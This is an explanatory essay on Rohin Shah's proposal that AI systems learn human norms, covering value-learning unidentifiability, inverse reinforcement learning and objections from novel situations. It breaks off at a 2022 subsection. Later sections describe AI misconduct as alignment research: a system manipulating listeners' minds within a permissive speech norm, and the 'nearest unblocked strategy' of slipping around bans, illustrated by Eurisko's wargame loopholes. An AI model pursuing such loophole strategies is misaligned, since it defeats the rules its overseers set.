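# Rohin Shah's "Following human norms" and the objection from novel situations

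## The problem in 2018: behaviour alone does not reveal what people value

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The system infers its goal from evidence about people, usually their behaviour, instead of using a goal written by its designer. In January 2019 Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, proposed a more modest target in his essay "Following human norms". He suggested that an AI system could learn the rules that human groups enforce on their members, without learning everything that humans value. One reason he looked for a more modest target was that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had recently shown that even the whole of a person's behaviour is consistent with any values, unless the observer assumes something about how well the person pursues them.

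### Working backwards from behaviour

The terms "reward function" and "policy" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. A reward function scores actions or outcomes by how much an agent wants them ("utility function" means the same thing here). A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. A reward function for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. It is much less clear what the reward function should be for a robot that should scramble an egg, an example that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work.

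Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The largest published real-world use that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

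IRL has always had an identification problem, even for perfectly rational people, because different reward functions can lead to the same best policy. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So does adding β·h(next state) − h(current state) to the reward at every step, where h is any function that assigns a number to each state of the world and β is the factor by which the agent discounts the future. Along any path, these added terms cancel except for a constant that depends only on the starting point. But if someone applies the inferred reward function in a world where actions have different consequences, the best policy may differ from the one under the original reward function. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that this ambiguity can be resolved in principle, because observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

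### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much this matters depends on what the reward function is for. *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts that Shah began to assemble in late 2018, separates two aims. One is ambitious value learning, which *What is ambitious value learning?* defines as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a system maximising it could make the world better for people than they could make it themselves. Shah asked whether this would yield a good definition of what we want even with every practical advantage, including unlimited computing power and the ability to put a person into any simulated environment, with fake memories, to see what the person does.

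Narrow value learning aims to produce behaviour that people want within a limited domain, without any guarantee about behaviour outside it. Its simplest form is imitation. Route-finding and most work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are other examples.

Unlike imitation, the ambitious version needs a theory of human mistakes. To outdo people, a system has to distinguish what they wanted from what they did. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student obviously didn't want to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it, but that conclusion rests on knowing that people underestimate how long things take. In an interview with Shah for the podcast AXRP (2020), Daniel Filan summarised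 the point as being that we have to work out how people are trying to do something to work out what they are trying to do, and Shah agreed.

So why not learn both from the data?

### One equation, two unknowns

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018) model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blunders. The pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that this planner, given this reward function, produces exactly the behaviour that π describes.

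They then assume the observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. More observation wouldn't help, since the observer can already predict every action. But the observer still can't work out R, because p(R) = π is one equation with two unknowns, p and R.

Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Observing behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. Observing the agent in new environments, which helped above, does not help here, because π already specifies what the agent does in them. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

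Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to measure how bad a wrong guess could be. A policy's regret under a given reward function is the gap between the best achievable expected reward and the expected reward the policy earns. Using a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals, they conclude that for any policy the AI follows, some reward function compatible with the evidence gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

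The largest possible regret, D, is the gap between the best and worst policies under R, the reward function for which that gap is widest. The negated function −R also fits the evidence, and it ranks all policies in reverse. If the AI's policy falls short of the best by x under R, it falls short by D − x under −R, so its regret is at least D/2 under at least one of the two functions.

This worst-case bound does not show how likely the bad reward function is. A critic could fairly call −R an implausible hypothesis about a human being, but would have trouble explaining why from the data alone.

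### Tea in the morning, coffee in the evening

Suppose a person drinks tea every morning and coffee every evening, and makes no other choices. Armstrong and Mindermann give three ways to construct a planner and a reward function that together produce any given policy, including this one.

The indifferent planner produces the person's policy whatever the reward is, so the reward function can be zero everywhere. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 to each action the person chooses and 0 to the rest. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function is the negative of the greedy planner's.

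| Planner | Morning rewards | Evening rewards | Predicted choices | What a helper maximising the reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | tea 0, coffee 0 | tea 0, coffee 0 | tea, then coffee | anything |
| Greedy | tea 1, coffee 0 | tea 0, coffee 1 | tea, then coffee | tea, then coffee |
| Anti-greedy | tea −1, coffee 0 | tea 0, coffee −1 | tea, then coffee | coffee, then tea |

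All three readings predict the same two cups every day. On the first, the person wants nothing and acts out of routine. On the last, the person hates tea in the morning and coffee in the evening but always picks them anyway, so a helpful machine would swap the two drinks.

The greedy pair goes wrong once the policy covers a whole life, though it is more or less common sense for two cups a day. It gives a reward of 1 to the graduate student's late start and to the blunder that lost a chess game, because the person did those things too. Under this interpretation nobody ever makes a mistake, so a system that maximised the reward would repeat all the person's actual mistakes.

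### Why simplicity does not help

The standard solution in machine learning is Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, more surprisingly, that this fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object.

For any compatible pair, applying the planner p to the reward function R gives the policy in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Given the policy, each of the three degenerate pairs takes only a few more lines of code to write down, so their complexity is within a small constant of the minimum. If a pair correctly describes a person, flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward function gives another pair that fits equally well and is about as simple, but in which the person wants the exact opposite.

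The constant depends on the programming language, and the claim is false in a contrived language where the correct pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann seem justified in restricting themselves to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation have short programs.

The weaker step is the claim that the correct pair is not also near the minimum. They prove that the degenerate pairs are near it, but this further claim is their Conjecture 9, and the support for it is qualitative. A reasonable account of a person would have to include details such as how far an irrelevant number sways what the person will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier answers, which suggests that a reasonable pair contains information that the policy lacks. This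 argument is plausible but not conclusive. If the correct pair were itself the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, and a strict preference for the shortest would pick the right one. Even then, a person's goals and their opposite would differ in length by only a couple of minus signs, a small margin to rely on when choosing a powerful AI's goals.

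In the sequence, Shah introduced a post by Armstrong on the result and noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to every method machine learning uses to favour simple models. Shah still thought it suggested that those methods would fail too.

### What gets around the result

People work out what others want all the time, and they mostly agree with each other about it. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that do not come from observation. These "normative assumptions" cover what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. An AI system that had them could also infer what people want from their behaviour.

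One commenter on Armstrong's post thought this problem was easy to avoid. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he argued that this was enough to rule out reward functions on which he preferred stabbing himself. Armstrong agreed that any particular absurd reward function is easy to exclude. But a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and someone who keeps excluding them ends up specifying the right one by hand. The two never settled how many constraints would be enough, and there is no theorem that gives the number.

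Even if we could read people's reasoning, we would need further assumptions to infer what they value. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob and calls. She may want the money, or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he holds the better cards. Both explanations fit her call, though in this hand their reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If we could read Alice's reasoning and found that she was estimating the odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wants the money. But to recognise that she was doing so, we would have to assume we knew which part of her reasoning represented the cards.

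Asking people has the same limitation. Under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter suggested that the system first learn how people want their lives to go, then learn their values only from lives that go that way. Shah replied that this assumes people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. Shah thought this assumption was better than most of its kind, but still possibly false.

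### Learning the biases, 2019

Shah and three Berkeley colleagues tested how much a few weak assumptions would help in inferring values from behaviour. They built simulated demonstrators that moved around randomly generated 14×14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Of the six basic demonstrators, one was optimal and five had systematic faults: two kinds of inconsistency over time, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence. Each also had a noisy version that chose better actions more often but did not always choose the best, making twelve demonstrators in all. A neural network learned from 8,000 demonstrations to model how a demonstrator planned.

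Both algorithms in the experiment assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on similar tasks. One also received the true rewards for 7,000 of the tasks and had to infer the rest. The other received no rewards, but its planner began as an imitation of an optimal agent and was then adjusted, which amounts to assuming that people are roughly competent. The score was the true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum possible.

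On average across the twelve demonstrators, assuming optimality scored 67% and assuming noisy rationality scored 80%. Learning the planner scored about 90% with some known rewards and 86% without. When Shah and colleagues removed the competent starting point from the second algorithm, its score fell to 3%. This drop illustrates the theorem, because the same data were almost useless without the assumption about the planner.

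Shah and colleagues reached a mixed verdict, because neural networks plan imperfectly. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planning model reached 98%, against about 87% for the learned ones, and they concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The comparison somewhat favours the exact model, since it describes that demonstrator almost perfectly. Across all twelve demonstrators it averaged 72%, and for some of the noisy ones it fell below 10%. No humans took part in the experiments, and real people presumably have biases that nobody thought to simulate.

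### The theorem since then

Later work has not overturned the result. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite the impossibility theorems without dispute and study how wrong the inferred reward is when the assumed link between rewards and behaviour is slightly wrong. They derive exact conditions for the standard models of behaviour, all of which are versions of optimal or noisily optimal choice.

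Other recent progress also comes from adding assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction that becomes tractable because the researchers fix the reward for quitting at zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out conditions under which one popular method recovers the true reward up to a constant, including that rewards depend only on the state and that every action has a single certain outcome. If rewards may depend on actions, the ambiguity from the h payments described earlier returns. All of this assumes that the observer knows what kind of planner produced the behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann left open. Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to remove ambiguity and misspecification from IRL altogether, "except possibly in very narrow domains".

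## Shah's proposal of January 2019: learn what not to do

Shah's "Following human norms" starts from the idea that if nobody can recover people's values from their behaviour without strong assumptions, it would help if AI systems could learn something less than those values. A system that did exactly what we want would have to learn what we want, but the first powerful systems may not have to be that good. Shah thought we would probably be fine as long as we could keep learning and building better ones. On this view, steady progress will eventually produce systems that do what we want, provided no AI system makes a mistake bad enough to end that progress.

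Shah then split the problem of learning values in two: learning what to do and learning what not to do. He wanted safety research to concentrate on the second, because ordinary AI research will keep making progress on the first, and catastrophe happens when a system doesn't know what not to do. People solve the same problem with norms, which are rules that a group expects its members to follow and enforces with disapproval or punishment. For example, children learn not to litter, not to take other people's things, and what not to say in public, and a cleaner doesn't need to be told not to smash the vases.

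The argument is weakest where it links catastrophe to ignorance of norms, because a system might know that people forbid something and do it anyway. Shah proposed systems that both infer norms and follow them, but most of his case concerns inferring them.

### The success story and its limits

In Shah's picture of success, humans stay in charge of the future and use AI systems as tools for making better decisions and better technology. The result would look like superhuman intelligence to us today. If people still wanted an AI to colonise space and arrange it according to their values without supervision, they could take their time working out what those values are, solve the alignment problem for that kind of system, and only then build one. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)* (2019), Shah said that norm-following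 systems would behave in a fairly human way: "They don't do really crazy things that a human wouldn't do".

Shah claimed only that learning what not to do was plausibly sufficient to avoid catastrophe. He also argued that it was easier than ambitious value learning, but said he was not arguing that it was easier than corrigibility, an AI's willingness to be corrected. In the interview, corrigibility was probably the goal he was most excited about. He also named pitfalls, above all that AI may change the world faster than norms can adapt.

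Norms should be easier to learn than values, mainly because people are good at inferring and following them and do so all the time. Shah said in the interview that he can see someone trying to move a cabinet and go and help, but that inferring a person's long-term values and helping with those seems pretty hard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), humans tend from an early age to identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their communities. A more practical advantage is that researchers can list plenty of norms today and check whether a system follows them, which they can't do for "human values".

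### How norms differ from values

A commenter on the essay pointed out that it combined three differences between norms and values. The first is that norms mostly forbid actions. Some norms do require action, such as the expectation that you help an injured person in the street, and the commenter thought most techniques could learn both kinds. Another commenter noted that "not doing" is hard to define, since a robot that stands still in a doorway does nothing but still keeps everyone in the room.

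The second difference, which the first commenter thought the most important for AI, is that norms leave most of behaviour open. A reward function ranks every policy, so in principle it picks out a best one, whereas norms rule out some policies without ranking the rest. Shah saw this as a difficulty, because most current AI methods optimise something and norm-following is not obviously an optimisation problem. One partial answer is constrained reinforcement learning. In the version set out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023), the system looks for the policy π that maximises J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ. J(π, r) is π's expected total reward on its task, J(π, c) is its expected total on a measure c of forbidden conduct, and δ is the amount of violation tolerated. The task supplies the goal, and the norms only limit how the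 system may pursue it. This works for any norm that can be expressed as a numerical penalty on situations and actions. Some norms can't be expressed that way, as a consent example below shows.

Finally, norms belong to groups. A driver who wants to be safe may not care which side of the road people use, but still needs the group to agree on one, and so does a robot car. The commenter suggested that people realise their values by constructing norms. If so, a system that learns the norms directly can skip the hard step of working them out from values.

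Shah agreed with all of this. He thought researchers could pursue each difference separately, such as by learning constraints or studying how norms emerge among many learning agents. But he was much more optimistic about work that addressed all three together, because he thought they interact. In *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, an issue of his Alignment Newsletter, he distinguished norm inference from narrow value learning, which also learns what to do and can work with a single agent. He thought norm inference would probably give good results only in groups.

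### Inferring norms from the state of the world

Shah suggested two ways to infer norms, both of which scale up existing research. He told a commenter that written law would be a good place to start, but that it has too many edge cases when read literally, so a system also has to learn from behaviour and speech.

One route was to extend narrow value learning, and Shah's example was his paper with Krasheninnikov and colleagues, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). People have long arranged the world to suit themselves, so its current state is evidence of what they want. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah asked listeners to imagine a robot that arrives on Earth knowing physics but nothing about people. It sees liquids standing in glasses that would be very easy to tip over, and can infer that someone must want them there.

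In the paper's main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. The robot sees that the vase is intact, and it knows that Alice has been walking around the room for a while and that vases don't mend themselves. If she didn't care about vases, she would quite likely have broken this one by now.

The algorithm assumes that Alice's reward for a state s is θ·f(s), where f(s) lists features such as the number of broken vases and θ gives the weight she puts on each. It also assumes that she is noisily rational: the more is at stake, the more likely she is to choose well. For any θ, the algorithm can then calculate the probability of the state the robot now sees by adding up the probabilities of all the histories that lead to it. It searches for the θ that makes this state most likely. The robot adds the inferred reward, suitably weighted,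 to the reward it was given for its task.

Shah and colleagues compared this method with two rules that penalise side effects without learning anything about people. With all three, the robot kept the vase intact. When the room also contained a moving toy train, the rule against changing anything made the robot break the train immediately to keep it in place. In another test, the train needed a new battery to keep running, but the robot's instructions mentioned only the door. Under both penalty rules, using up a battery counted as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop. With the learning method, the robot inferred from the used battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to run, so it put in the other battery.

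The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot walked straight through it. If the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered more possible routes and avoided the vase. Similarly, people prefer an atmosphere with oxygen, but they didn't put the oxygen there, so the method would not infer that preference. The state of the world is evidence of what people have taken care not to do only where they had the chance to do it.

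These were small grid worlds with hand-picked features and known physics. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-built parts with learned ones and got simulated robots to reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of it. This was a technical advance in learning what to do, rather than what not to do.

The method covers only part of what Shah wanted from norm learning. It infers the preferences of one person, Alice, and nobody in her room disapproves of anything. It also doesn't avoid the identification problem. Shah acknowledged in a post about the paper that without well-chosen features the algorithm would typically learn a degenerate reward, such as 1 for the current state of the world and 0 for every other state. If the robot didn't know that dust settles by itself, it would also infer that Alice likes her vases dusty.

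### Joining a team

The other route was ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to work with teammates it has never coordinated with before. The applications in 2019 were tasks such as soccer. Shah expected that in more realistic settings the agent would have to work out the norms of the group it joined. He liked that the problem included the group from the start, and he suggested that ad hoc teamwork could restate AI safety as a whole as the problem of dropping an AI into a "team" of humans and having it coordinate well with them.

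Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024) comes close to this. In it, a newcomer assumes that the others share a set of norms and mostly comply with them while pursuing their own desires. It doesn't know the norms, but it can infer them from who complies and who violates them. Groups that began with different beliefs about the norms could also converge on a shared set. All the agents were simulated, so the newcomer's assumption about the others was safe.

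### The unwritten part of a contract

Shah drew on Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) for the idea that norms fill in what instructions leave out. The paper applies the law and economics of contracts to AI. Even a seemingly complete contract, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, has gaps. The parties don't intend delivery if a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. Contracts still work because courts and customs supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, and that better engineering will not eliminate them.

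The paper's example also involves a vase. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A person hired on the same terms walks around it, because she expects to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. But if the boxes held medical equipment that patients urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase, unless perhaps those patients held it sacred. On this account, she relies on common sense about which actions her community will punish. Building any particular set of norms into a machine would therefore be as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Shah took this as a warning against writing the norms down by hand, not against learning them. That seems right, since the paper goes on to call for robots that can read a community's norms "whatever its content".

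The paper also proposes a machine counterpart of guilt to give a system a reason to follow the norms it has learned. The system assigns a loss to any action that it predicts the community would judge wrongful. This partly fills the gap in Shah's argument, but a loss is weaker than a prohibition because a large enough reward for moving boxes would outweigh it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need norms, whereas Shah argued that norm-following is plausibly sufficient for the lesser goal of avoiding catastrophe. Both claims could be true, but neither implies the other, since norms might be indispensable for alignment and still not prevent a disaster. Neither claim has been proved. The case for necessity rests partly on the claim that norms can't be reduced to preferences, because what a person prefers to do often already depends on a guess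 about how others will react. That is plausible for many everyday choices, but it doesn't show that a system with very good knowledge of individuals would be unable to predict what they will jointly condemn.

### Do norms escape the unidentifiability result?

Shah argued that humans learn norms, so the problem of learning them must be solvable. Human learning is good evidence that it can be done, but only weak evidence of what a learner needs to start with. People may bring assumptions to norms that a machine lacks, just as they do when they guess what others want. So learning norms may not avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any reward function fits a person's behaviour given a suitable planner, and Shah did not argue that it does.

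A more direct argument is that norms, unlike values, show up in how other people react. Suppose an observer knows the complete policy of everyone in a town, including who scowls, complains or fetches the manager when somebody jumps a queue. The observer then knows which conduct draws complaints, whatever the complainers want. A system that only has to predict these reactions never has to divide anyone's behaviour into a planner and a reward function. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built simulated agents along these lines. Each agent could see every punishment in the group, learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and had a built-in motivation to punish as the group did. Norms emerged without the agents sharing their rewards or policies.

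The observer still has to recognise when something is a punishment. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines a sanction without referring to a hidden reward, as socially caused information that reverses which of two actions is more likely. But a stranger's remark that the bridge ahead is closed can do that too, without expressing disapproval. The theory also describes sanctions as conveying approval or disapproval, which an observer can detect only by interpreting what people mean.

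People usually comply, so there is usually no punishment to observe. The observer then has to infer the rule from what people don't do, which again makes it hard to tell what is forbidden from what people simply don't choose. Someone who drinks tea every morning never drinks coffee then, but no rule forbids it. Kim and colleagues found this problem in learning safety constraints from demonstrations. They assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's task and its reward, and look for profitable actions that the demonstrator passed up, since those are probably forbidden. But the method tends to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. Their remedy is to watch many tasks in the same environment, since a rule against breaking plates should hold for making toast as well as for washing up. To identify the constraint exactly, their theorem requires a different expert policy for each combination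 of situation and action, which means 400 policies for a grid of 100 squares with four moves. The constraint must also keep each of those experts from earning more reward. Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as a distraction on realistic problems, and settle for a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and is nearly as safe. Because they assume the reward is known, they avoid the main difficulty in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, where it is unknown.

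Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, directly compared norm inference with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In their example, a robot should give care if and only if the patient's last signal was consent. The patient signals only occasionally, so the right action may depend on a signal from a while ago. Standard IRL, whose rewards depend only on the present situation, led to the wrong action between 30% and 70% of the time in each of 500 trials. They designed the example to make standard IRL fail, and adding the last signal to the description of the situation would have solved the problem. But they reply that a designer who knew what to add would practically know the norm already.

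Their own method searches for short logical rules that the observed behaviour satisfies much better than random behaviour would. It relies on a preference for short rules and needs someone to supply terms such as "consent given". It is also meant to work on a demonstrator that follows no norms and only maximises a reward. They count this as an advantage, which it is for predicting behaviour, but it means the method can find a "norm" where there is only a habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* likewise judges a purely behavioural account of norms difficult to support.

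Norm inference therefore needs assumptions too, but weaker ones, and its mistakes are easier to find. If a system wrongly believes that a community forbids something, someone may eventually do it without anyone objecting, which would reveal the mistake. No behaviour could expose a wrong reward function like this, because some planner paired with that reward function would always produce the same behaviour. Checking norms against people's reactions works only for things that people do, so it can't help with an action that nobody has ever been able to take.

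## The objection from novel situations and the first replies, 2019–2022

Shah raised this objection himself. In his essay, he asked what could go wrong with powerful norm-following systems that would not go wrong if ambitious value learning succeeded. In *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, he wrote that the most notable problem is that powerful AI will speed up technological development, which will change the world and may create a need for new norms. Norm-following systems "may not be able to create or adapt to these new norms".

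The objection covers several different failures, which don't all have the same remedy. The norms may not cover a new action. They may permit it because nobody could previously do it well enough to cause harm. They may conflict, or forbid the one thing everybody would want. Or they may change too slowly to restrain a system that searches for whatever they still allow.

### When the norms are silent

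Suppose AI makes ten new kinds of action possible, such as sending a thousand copies of the same negotiator into a thousand meetings at once. Nobody has done any of them before, so nobody has objected to them or tolerated them. If each is either permitted or forbidden, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of norms, or more than a million with twenty new kinds of action, and all of them fit the past record equally well.

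As in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the evidence does not settle the answer, but the ambiguity is easier to resolve here. The community's verdict on one of the ten actions cuts the candidate sets to 512, and verdicts on all ten leave one. Fewer verdicts might be enough if people judge several of the actions for the same reason, but the system would then have to know that reason.

Until the verdicts arrive, the system needs a default rule, either a permissive one that allows whatever the norms don't forbid or a restrictive one that forbids whatever they don't allow. Suppose a harmless new action brings a benefit B, a harmful one does damage H, and a fraction p of new actions are harmful. Allowing an unknown action does more good than harm on average only if (1 − p)B > pH, or p < B/(B + H). If the damage is 100 times the benefit, the permissive rule meets this condition only when fewer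 than about 1% of new actions are harmful. The rule looks indefensible if the damage could be a catastrophe that ends our chance to build better systems.

But the strict rule does the most damage to Shah's goal of using AI to speed up progress, because much of progress consists of doing things that no existing norm has explicitly allowed.

People seem to choose a default for actions that no rule covers according to how they learned the rules. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, report experiments in which people who learned prohibitions tended to infer that anything else was allowed, while people who learned permissions tended to infer that anything else was forbidden. In experiments published in 2018, people who learned one rule of each kind still tended to infer that other actions were allowed, though less so when an action was potentially harmful. This is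 a problem for a research programme about learning what not to do, because a system that generalised from prohibitions as people do would adopt the permissive default, and its safety would depend on how well it recognised potential harm in something new.

### Permitted acts at superhuman skill

A commenter on Shah's essay imagined a strong norm that lets people say whatever they like and encourages them to say things others will find interesting. Among humans this is harmless because people can do little more than avoid being totally dull. An AI could follow the same norm by producing words that effectively hack the listener's brain to maximize their interest. Shah agreed that this was a potential problem and considered it a case of fast-moving technology that needs fast-moving norms.

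This case differs from silence because the norm covers the action and permits it, so even the strict default rule would let the AI speak. The norm sets no limit on the speaker's skill because none was needed before. A milder version from the same thread is that media already amplify controversy instead of truth, and can do so without breaking any norm about free speech.

### The robot outside the burning flat

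Another commenter described a robot at a burning flat. Someone inside needs help, but the robot has learned not to enter private property without an invitation, so it stays outside.

Shah proposes handling such edge cases by learning from behaviour and speech as well as from written rules. That seems sufficient here, because the situation is not new to humans. People have always broken down doors in fires without being blamed for it, and a system that had seen or read about a few such cases would learn the exception along with the rule. Law contains a large written record of how people settle conflicts between rules, and *Learning societal values from law* proposes turning legal data into training signals for AI.

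The remedy works less well when the conflict itself has no close precedent. Suppose a system could trace a new epidemic only by reading a whole city's private messages overnight. People have had few chances to show whether privacy or saving lives should come first in a case like that.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

So far the system has been trying to comply with norms but failing to find out how. A system with a strong goal of its own might instead treat norms as obstacles. *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how such a system, when designers ban its best plan, is likely to move to the next-best one, which is often almost the same plan with just enough changed to escape the ban. If the goal is to make people happy and the designers forbid administering heroin, the system will very likely find another chemical or trick with much the same effect.

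The article gives three preconditions. The system must choose plans by their consequences, work in a domain too rich for anyone to list all the similar plans, and lack a full grasp of what its designers value. A ban on the centre square in tic-tac-toe works perfectly, because anyone can check that no other square is almost the centre. In the real world, even a simple word may cover a very irregular set of things. "Poisonous" describes an extremely complicated set of molecules, so a list of banned molecules is likely to have gaps.

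A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quoted an early real example. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each fleet to hold some tonnage back from battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko evaluated designs that used warships as the tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones. The rules explicitly permitted such swaps, but players had used them only in desperation. The tournament directors made swapping slower from 1982, and by Lenat's account the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole was to have a ship sink itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

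When a commenter asked Shah how pessimistic he was about this problem, he said it was too early to tell. He thought such strategies were very likely if the norms were hard-coded and never updated. He said it might be fine if the norms evolved, but they would have to evolve as fast as the world changed.

Even that may be too slow for the harms Shah most wanted to prevent. Communities often make a rule after somebody has done something bad, so the bad thing happens at least once. That is tolerable for vases and wargames, but a rule made after a catastrophe would come too late, however quickly people agreed on it.

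A system could avoid harms before they occur by learning the general rule behind a series of bans. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the pattern repeats with red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and "black vases with cloisonné enammel". Under the proposal, the robot would treat the bans as examples and look for what they have in common. The more ambitious hope is that, with varied enough examples, it would infer restrictions as remote from them as "Don't imprison small children".

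One commenter thought the problem artificial. If a grandfather yells at a child for breaking a white vase in his shop, the child doesn't conclude that breaking the other stock is allowed. Another pointed out that neural networks tend to settle on simple explanations, and a rule with an exemption for blue vases is more complicated than a rule about all vases. The reply was that a preference for simplicity helps only when the unwanted rule is the more complicated one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may well be simpler than what they intended.

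*Nearest unblocked strategy* is more pessimistic. If human values are as complex as it supposes, people are unlikely to be able to produce a set of examples that covers every kind of bad plan. It recommends that AI systems work only within conservative categories of approved strategies, which is the strict default rule again and has the same drawback.

### Stopping to ask

A system could avoid committing to either default rule by asking people when it encounters something new. Shah's newsletter of January 2019 already included an algorithm of roughly this kind, by Daniel Brown, Yuchen Cui and colleagues. It looks for situations where its uncertainty about the reward function could make it behave badly, and asks for demonstrations there. In their experiments, it did better than other methods of choosing what to ask about. But such a system asks only about situations it has identified as uncertain.

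Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, score each round by the chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake and multiply these chances together. A system with a 99.9% chance of avoiding such a mistake in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding one over a thousand rounds. They prove that in general an algorithm either constantly asks a mentor for help or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless, the algorithm can ask less and less often and its performance will still approach the mentor's.

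Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to systems that also have to do something useful. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help or further assumptions, the system can't tell which is which. Their system follows its default algorithm most of the time and asks for help in unfamiliar situations, which it recognises by measuring how far they are from any it has met before. The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between nearby situations.

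The guarantee gets much weaker as situations become more complicated. If a situation takes n numbers to describe, the bound on total regret (here the shortfall compared with the mentor) grows as the number of steps T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), and the bound on average regret per step shrinks as T to the power −1/(2n + 2). Halving that average bound takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and 2^22, or about four million, times as many when n is 10. These are worst-case bounds, and a real system might do far better.

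Two of the theorem's assumptions are hard to satisfy when a system is learning norms. First, the measure of distance has to capture the differences that matter. A conversation with a superhumanly interesting speaker may look much like any other, so the system would not ask the mentor. Second, the mentor has to know what to do. In the theorem, the mentor always has an action to demonstrate, and the system is compared only with the mentor. But people may have no answer, or several, when an action has only just become possible.

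### Norms among octopuses

Some of these doubts came up again in 2022, in the discussion of a talk in Singapore. The speaker proposed aligning AI systems with norms that people decide on collectively for each role the systems play, such as assistant or adviser, rather than with people's preferences.

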